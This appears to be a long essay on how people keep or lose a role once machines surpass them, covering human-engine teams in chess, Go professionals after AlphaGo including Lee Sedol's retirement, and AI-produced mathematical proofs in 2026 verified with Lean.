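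A person who adds four or five points in a hundred may not always find it worth the time. Nine of the 30 players usually teamed up with an engine but let it play alone when they had other obligations. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third.

People could improve a stronger machine's play for roughly 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. That is longer than the contest between unaided players and computers, which Kasparov thought was interesting only from about 1994 to 2004.

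### The condition for a person to help

Suppose that a machine makes the right choice with probability p. A person reviews its choices, corrects a share d of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. The team is then right with probability

p + (1 − p)d − pf.

The person helps only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled choices, so (1 − p)d must be greater than pf. Rearranged, the condition is

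d/f > p/(1 − p).

The person improves on the machine's choices only if their chance of correcting a wrong choice, divided by their chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than the odds that the machine is right. The ratio of these two chances measures how well the person can tell the machine's mistakes from its successes. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the person has to be more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong choice as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99.9% of the time, they have to be more than 999 times as likely.

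If a machine is right 80 percent of the time, a person who corrects 20 percent of its errors and spoils 2 percent of its correct choices raises the team's accuracy to 82.4 percent. If the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time, the same person lowers the team's accuracy to 97.9 percent. To help at that level, the person would have to spoil fewer than about one in 5,000 correct choices. A useful partner can therefore become harmful just because the machine improves, even if the person's skill stays the same.

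A person can avoid most of this harm by intervening rarely. The condition applies only to the decisions they weigh in on, and they can choose ones where the machine is less reliable. If an engine is right 99 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time when a second engine disagrees with it, someone who steps in only at the disagreements needs a ratio above 1.5. Cramton and Stephen's comparison of Shredder with Fritz worked this way. As engines improve, such disagreements will probably become rarer and harder to settle.

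The condition also assumes that every mistake matters equally. If letting an error through does 100 times as much harm as spoiling a correct choice, the ratio required at p = 0.999 falls from 999 to about 10. A person who doesn't improve ordinary decisions may therefore still be useful as a check on rare and very damaging ones, such as a harmful action by one of Anthropic's research agents.

### Correspondence chess with engines

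In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. This leaves ample time for a thorough search and for a person to find something the engine missed. Draw rates in the ICCF's world championship finals suggest that players find less and less. The rates for the first 32 finals come from the records of the league CCLA.

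| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 58.8% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

The dip in the 32nd final came largely from one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. Players drew 116 of the 120 games that did not involve him, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. For the 33rd final, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov and, like the winners, drew all their other games, so they finished half a point behind. In the 34th final, 54 percent of the games had finished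 by August 2026, all of them draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, maintains that people still mattered in it. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he writes that his new opening ideas and long-term plans were "human inspired and directed", and that engines still plan poorly when the pawn structure is fixed. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) includes an example from an earlier game. The engines of the time rated most highly a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

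His example from the world final ended in a draw instead. He had a four-step plan to lure a black pawn down the board, and it took him 37 moves to get the pawn to the second of its planned squares. He believed he could force the next advance, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something else, but still only drew. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

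That error counts toward f, the share of correct choices that a person spoils. Even a player who always follows the engine will occasionally enter the wrong move, and when nearly every other game is a draw, such a mistake can help decide a championship.

However, the draws do not prove that people contribute nothing. These results suggest that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a player with better ideas than any engine could not beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Chess may have no room left for improvement, while science and engineering still do. The finals also include no engine playing alone, so nobody can compare an engine's score with the players' scores.

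Different scoring might reveal smaller differences between players. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98 percent and describes a trial with 13 strong players in which a drawn game can still earn one side more points than the other. If some players consistently scored higher under such a system, they would be adding something that the ordinary score doesn't show.

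### Human–AI teams outside chess

Experiments in other fields fit the condition fairly well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams improved on the better performer when that was the person, and did worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, although far fewer experiments tested creative work. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's.

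Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested language models as medical advisers in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Their *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* reports that the models alone, given a full written case, named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Even if these people never corrected a model's error, they must have lost about 64 percent of its right answers. Few of them can have rejected good advice on purpose. Many left out symptoms that the model needed, or failed to pick the right suggestion out of its reply. Better ways of asking questions could recover much of that loss without improving anyone's medical knowledge.

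A person could still help with AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat people's research decisions 64 percent of the time, so someone who sometimes overruled it would improve the results if they were more than 1.8 times as likely to overrule it when their own choice was better as when Claude's choice was better. The models of 2025 only matched people, so any ratio above 1 would have been enough.

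### When people choose the goal

The rules of chess fix the goal, but in most work somebody has to decide what to aim for. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) paraphrases the writer David Brin's picture of a mind that is part computer and part human, in which the computer supplies processing power and the human part supplies "desire, setting goals and aims".

The condition above makes sense only where a choice can be right or wrong independently of what people want, which is a good objection to generalising from chess. If a town has to choose between a new school and a new clinic, a machine may forecast the costs and benefits of each far better than any resident can. But which one the town should prefer still depends partly on what its residents care about, and they don't have to out-think the machine to have a say in that.

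But the objection applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, because most of what people call setting goals at work is choosing a means to some further goal. For example, a laboratory that wants to cure a disease has to choose a protein to study, and a machine could be better at choosing it. As machines take over such choices, people are left with fewer and broader decisions.

Choosing a goal directs a team without adding to its ability, and people need to understand the options to choose well. Cramton and Stephen could choose between two engines' suggestions because they could play through the lines on a board and see where each one led. A person who cannot follow the machine's reasoning has to rely on its description of the options, which gives the machine a large influence on the goal too.

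## Go players after AlphaGo: how people respond to being surpassed

Chess programs took decades to overtake people, so players had time to find a useful role alongside the programs. Go professionals had less warning. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory, and there are far more possible positions than a computer can search. Many people expected human intuition to stay ahead for years. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. By the end of 2017, players could study with programs stronger than any person.

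### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, which became famous as a triumph of human intuition. But according to 김 (2026), in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*, Lee told an audience in March 2026 that he would never have played the move against a person. He said he played it only to provoke a bug in AlphaGo, knowing that it went against his own philosophy of the game, and that he had never done such a thing before or since.

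Lee Sedol resigned as a professional on 19 November 2019, aged 36. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) lists 18 international and 32 domestic victories over his 24-year career. CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Lee's later explanations go beyond not wanting to come second. In an interview with 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, he said he had wanted to advance the technique of Go or set a direction that inspired other players. Once everyone had to understand and follow AI, he saw no way to do either, and his work lost its meaning. He had also learned Go as an art, in which there should be no right answers, and now players studied with the answer sheet in front of them. He also found playing the machine unpleasant. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing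 Tennis Against a Wall*, he recalled that it had no rhythm and played so well that he felt alienated.

Lee has since become friendlier towards AI without retracting any of this. At an event in March 2026, run by a startup that sells AI agents, he described a Go program aloud and the agents built it in about 20 minutes. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that he thought the program was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다* (2026) reports that he lost to it and smiled, and that he called AI a collaborator rather than an opponent. But in the August interview he still described himself as the first person to lose his job to AI. He also said he would play the 2016 match again, because it was an honour to be the first, and he regretted preparing so little for it.

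He had lost the prospect of being the person other players learned from, though nobody had dismissed him and he could still have entered tournaments against other people.

### What happened to professional play

The players who stayed got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They compared each move with the one that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would have played. If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52 percent, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

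Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The study also identified the novel move in each game, meaning the first one that produced a sequence never seen before. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, and all other moves by about 0.6. Before AlphaGo, a novel move lost a player about 0.6 points more than other moves did, but afterwards the difference was only about 0.1. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier.

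A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, 0.6 percentage points per move comes to about 18 percentage points of winning chances that a professional no longer gives away in the opening. This does not help anyone win more often against other professionals, because their opponents have improved too.

Players might merely have memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

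- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and found an improvement there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would be of no use. These had improved as well.
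- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that copied ideas would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty remained.

Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. The study compares play before and after AlphaGo, which reached every professional at once, so it has no comparison group of players without AI. But the quality of play had been flat for a long time before 2016, so AI is still by far the most likely cause.

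Other measures suggest a less abrupt change. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how closely connected the fights on a board are. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. A high score means that one move can affect many parts of the board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, the score stayed fairly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

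The climb began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with the first programs to use a new search method, such as Crazy Stone around 2006, but their only evidence for the link is the timing. A high score doesn't by itself indicate skill either, since beginners and random players score higher than masters. Error rates are more informative. People have learned to enter positions like those the programs play, but they still handle them worse, with professionals making more mistakes as fights accumulate in the middle of the game while strong programs' error rates stay low.

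The burst of new openings may not have lasted. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews research on four centuries of recorded games, in which superhuman AI appears to have been a modest and short-lived disruption. According to the paper, the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Players who can all see the same games will tend to copy the same openings, even if they don't use an engine.

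AI feedback does seem to add to this loss of variety. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) uses a natural experiment on an online chess platform, comparing the days around changes to its AI feedback feature with the days around unrelated changes. The variety of strategies fell as players gained more experience with AI analysis. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences of style, though all thought that surprise still mattered in games between people.

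In a lecture reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), Lee said that AI has widened the gap between the best players and the rest because the best players use it best. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, he compared the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's leading player, to that between heaven and earth, and concluded that people's ability rises quickly when they study AI. If he is right, being surpassed by a machine has made the strongest players better and left everyone else further behind them.

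The public does not seem to have lost interest. Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also credits the publicity with attracting new interest. According to The Decoder, Kasparov thinks that AI has not hurt chess and that people still want to follow human players. These are impressions, and Lee wrote his for the blog of Google, the company behind AlphaGo. Counts of players and viewers from before and after 2016 would be much better evidence.

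### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the machine's moves were good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such reasons from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess without human games. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples, then found chess positions in which each pattern mattered.

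In one such position, most players would capture with a rook and press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only way to keep an advantage.

Four grandmasters first solved a set of these puzzles unaided. They then saw AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

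| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 25 percent to 46 percent, a gain of 11 puzzles, but the fourth gained only one. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so an easier second set could explain part of the rise. The preprint states that the results "show an improvement" in the grandmasters' ability to find such moves. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says the results "suggest" an improvement, which is about as strong a claim as the data can support.

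The experiment also began with ideas the researchers had selected for being teachable. It gives some reason to think that the best human players can learn some of the ideas previously found only in the machine, but it cannot show how much. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

### Promethean shame and the blows to human pride

Sixty years before AlphaGo, the German philosopher Günther Anders described a feeling like Lee's. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he recalls visiting an exhibition of machines with a companion who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the man was ashamed of his clumsy body in front of such precise machines, and of having been born rather than designed. He called this "Promethean shame". Prometheus, who brought fire to humankind in Greek myth, stands for pride in making things,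 but Anders thought people had come to feel inferior to the things they made.

Anders feared that people who felt ashamed beside their machines would try to remodel themselves to suit them. Someone deciding whether to join a superintelligence could likewise want to merge with it out of shame, even if nothing they valued required it.

Some of what Lee says fits Anders's description. In April 2026, he said AlphaGo had made him feel that Go players had been "frogs in a well", a Korean phrase for people who mistake their small surroundings for the world (The Korea Herald, *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown*, 2026). But he was embarrassed about how little players had understood, which they could improve by studying. His main complaint was that he had lost a role, and a person can lose a role without being ashamed of having a body. Other players were sad that their champion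 had lost but enthusiastic about the new style of play, so Promethean shame is at most one of several reactions.

The other common way of describing the experience comes from Sigmund Freud, who in 1917 listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed people among the animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis showed that people do not fully control their own minds. Later writers have added computers as a fourth. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for example, counts Alan Turing's work as the fourth because it ended the belief that only people process information intelligently.

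The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin leaves out the worst part for Lee, which was that a machine outdid him at his own work. Learning that the Earth goes round the Sun changed what people thought of themselves, but bakers could bake as well as before and customers still needed bread. A machine that does someone's work better can also change what other people want from them.

### What "outpaced" assumes

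People who say that humanity is falling behind usually compare how fast humans and AI change. Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые* summarises a journal article that makes this comparison. The journal article notes that the human brain has hardly changed in 300,000 years, while AI systems change within months or even weeks. It calls this a mismatch of evolutionary pace and proposes using technology to develop human abilities faster than natural selection can.

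This comparison is between biological evolution and engineering, but people don't usually get better at things by evolving. Professional Go players improved within a few years of 2016 without any change in their biology, after 66 years in which their play had barely changed. They didn't catch up with the machines, so the comparison may be right that machines will stay ahead, but it is wrong if it means that people can't improve without new biology.

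Calling someone "outpaced" also assumes that both sides can be measured on one scale. In Go they can, since every game has a winner. Lee also judged play by its originality, but AlphaGo undermined that measure too, because anyone with a program can now check within seconds whether an original move works. Few activities are so easy to score. Even if a machine can prove harder theorems than any teacher, a frightened ten-year-old might still prefer to learn fractions from the teacher.

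The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" for a similar reason. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how merely solving problems faster makes a system superhuman if it lacks self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence. She distinguishes being faster or more accurate than people from being more than human, and argues that using one word for both devalues people by treating them as collections of task scores.

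Vallor is right that winning at Go does not make a program greater than a person, and anyone who feels worthless after losing to one has accepted a poor measure of worth. But her argument concerns what people should conclude about themselves, and it doesn't make the machines any less capable. AlphaGo needed neither empathy nor self-reflection to beat Lee, and a superintelligence might not need them to take control of decisions people now make. Vallor also accepts that powerful AI is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it better.

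How much a player loses by coming second to a machine depends on what that player valued in Go. Professionals mostly compete with one another, and a title means as much as it did when the best player in the world was human, provided the audience still cares. Players can also still enjoy understanding a difficult position or beating an equal. But only one player can be the first to discover an opening, and players have less reason to consult the second-best authority on a position. A mathematician whose theorem a machine proves first suffers a similar loss. Lee cared most about discovery and leadership, so he lost more than a player who mainly enjoyed competing.

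### Feeling like a spectator and losing influence

Feeling like a spectator is different from having no influence. A person has influence if choosing differently would change what happens. The results of Lee's own games still depended entirely on the moves he and his opponent chose. But he had lost most of his influence over how Go developed, because players now consulted programs to learn what to do in the opening. His sense of being superfluous was accurate about his role in developing the game and had little to do with his role in his own games.

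People can also lose influence without noticing. If thousands of players take their openings from the same few engines, each may enjoy the game and feel free to choose, while the engines largely determine what they play. Lee says he can no longer bring himself to doubt the moves of programs from after 2020. Someone in that position can still reject the advice but has no grounds to do so. 경향신문's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Lee warned that AI could take the initiative in thinking away from people, and that this would no longer be collaboration.

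Asking people how they feel is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are only watching, since they might be content after they have stopped making any decision that matters, or anxious while they are still in charge. Lee's delight with the Go program he described in March 2026, for example, didn't show how much he had contributed. He said he had done basically nothing technical, but he had proposed that it teach beginners on smaller boards, and the agents built it that way.

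Go players as a group have kept more control than Lee's story suggests. Their associations decide who may enter a tournament and whether players may consult an engine during a game, and they could make those rules without beating AlphaGo. The associations can enforce the rules because a Go program does nothing outside the game and its users can switch it off. A superintelligence might not be limited in either way.

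## Mathematicians in 2026: whether people can follow what machines discover

AI changed how professionals open a game of Go, but this matters only to people who care about Go. In 2026 AI systems began to outdo mathematicians at original research that other sciences build on. Mathematicians now have theorems that a computer has checked but nobody fully understands.

### From literature searches to the Riemann hypothesis

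In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao saw AI at the time mainly as a way to save effort on tedious work such as literature searches.

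Original proofs followed within months. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first fairly famous problem that a language model resolved. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. The AI generated the arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts.

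On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. According to OpenAI's proof, it can, at least when a specially designed external force pushes the fluid, a case the prize problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

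People had already brought the problem close to a solution. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying everyone agreed this would be the next of the seven to be solved. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two men accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The episode is good evidence that machines can finish solving a hard problem, but weaker evidence that they could have found the approach without people.

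The next release relied much less on such an effort. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

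A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. The others are unconfirmed until experts or Lean have checked them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

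Outsiders cannot check one of OpenAI's later claims at all. On 26 October the company announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the most classical and compelling of the institute's seven problems. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-known exceptions, all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any given value stays close to a known estimate. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but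 no ordinary written proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Two other claims from that day are less certain. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that a flow can break down even without an external force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November. If the proof holds up, a person working without AI reached the same result at about the same time.

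### What Lean certifies

A Lean user writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why this is safer than asking one AI to check another's work. The kernel applies fixed rules instead of making statistical guesses, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

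Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone entered it but forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland ran his own checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof could be wrong only if the experts had misread the hypothesis or several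 separate checkers shared a fault.

Few results are so easy to confirm. People had agreed on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone offered a proof, but a theorem about a newly invented object needs new definitions that someone has to read.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The flawed proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof. Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the written argument.

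They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the two prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen believes the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, no computer has checked the argument that mathematicians are studying in the paper.

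The same paper argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't stop experts from comparing one paper with one body of code, and machines can help them. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it pointed out the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

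### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A person who understands a theorem grasps why it holds well enough to use the reason elsewhere. Klainerman illustrates this with two 19th-century mathematicians. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then related the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra.

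Buckmaster hoped that insight into Navier–Stokes would give researchers new tools for studying fluids, and perhaps better models of turbulence. So far, researchers have gained little from OpenAI's 166-page paper. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Klainerman thinks that even a clear version would teach people little about real fluids, because the flows in the paper are highly unphysical and probably unstable.

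The Riemann proof is even harder to follow. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and Maynard noted that no person yet fully understood it. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) describes how Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his own work. The proof simplified his research, but weeks later he still didn't know whether anyone understood it.

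Some of this difficulty will pass. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof within two days, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. Long human proofs are also hard to absorb. The one that Klainerman and others completed on the stability of black holes runs to well over 2,000 pages, but they could presumably explain the parts they wrote, whereas readers of Claude's proof can ask only Claude.

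### The time it takes to read

The model produces manuscripts much faster than people can study them. As a rough illustration, suppose an expert needs 100 hours to study one of the October manuscripts properly. Studying all 722 would take 72,200 hours, or about 40 working years at 1,800 hours a year. If the model took three hours to produce each one, studying them would take about 33 times as long as producing them.

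Forty experts could finish in a year if any of them could read any manuscript, but most research papers have only a few qualified readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Poor writing adds to the work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it out if he had received it as a journal editor.

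Formal proofs save readers some of this time. If 42 percent of the manuscripts needed no further check for correctness, checking the others would take about 23 working years on the same assumption. People who wanted to understand the results would still have to read all the manuscripts.

Reading the formal proofs instead is also impractical. One person reading Alpöge's 17 million lines at ten seconds a line would need 26 working years. The press reports' figure of 250,000 pages for a prose version is doubtful because Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

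Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic for the same reason. A software company can at least run a program to see whether it works. Mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a theorem is true, but they also want to understand why it is true.

### What mathematicians expect

Klainerman expects people to keep doing the most creative work. He regards proof as the way mathematicians validate discoveries, and thinks that if machines did all the proving, people would still decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating. He thinks famous open problems suit AI because somebody has already formulated the question and developed the ideas around it. Many of the best new questions have come from outside mathematics, especially physics.

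Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects machines to do that work too. He ended his prize lecture in July by predicting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. The effect on them may be a reason to make such forecasts carefully, but it isn't evidence that this one is wrong.

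Recent forecasts about proofs have mostly been too slow. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of the year. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI rose within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

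There is less evidence about whether machines can come up with their own questions and concepts. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. If he was right, Claude may have helped to create such mathematics or such a link. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor, sees the proof largely as a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. The proof could rest on those structures and still contain new ideas, but nobody can settle how much is new until someone understands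 it.

Other mathematicians are more concerned with what they have already lost or gained than with what machines will eventually do. Hugo Duminil-Copin said the October release had "annihilated" his field of research. Marcus du Sautoy is grateful to AI for helping him solve a conjecture after 40 years of work, since he might otherwise have died without knowing the answer. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares the Riemann proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and doesn't consider it mathematics. Nestor Guillen of New York University expects people to go on solving problems just as they go on dancing. Cheng and Guillen resemble Go players who still enjoy the game, but few universities pay people to play Go. In the same article, Hannah Fry asks how anyone would justify funding a mathematics department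 if machines could advance the subject faster and more cheaply.

### Which parts have passed to machines

By December 2026 machines could find proofs of many precisely stated problems that experts had been unable to solve, but the machines still failed often. OpenAI published 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, leaving out successes it judged minor. Sutherland wants it to release the failures as well. The Riemann proof took more human direction than most of the October results. Alpöge chose promising approaches and worked through repeated attempts with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can tell how much he added without a run in which Claude worked alone, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

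Software now checks the steps of a proof wherever a formal version exists. People still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, and they should continue to have this role because their intended meaning is the standard for judging the match. But it could become a small job if machines compare the texts and people read only the key definitions.

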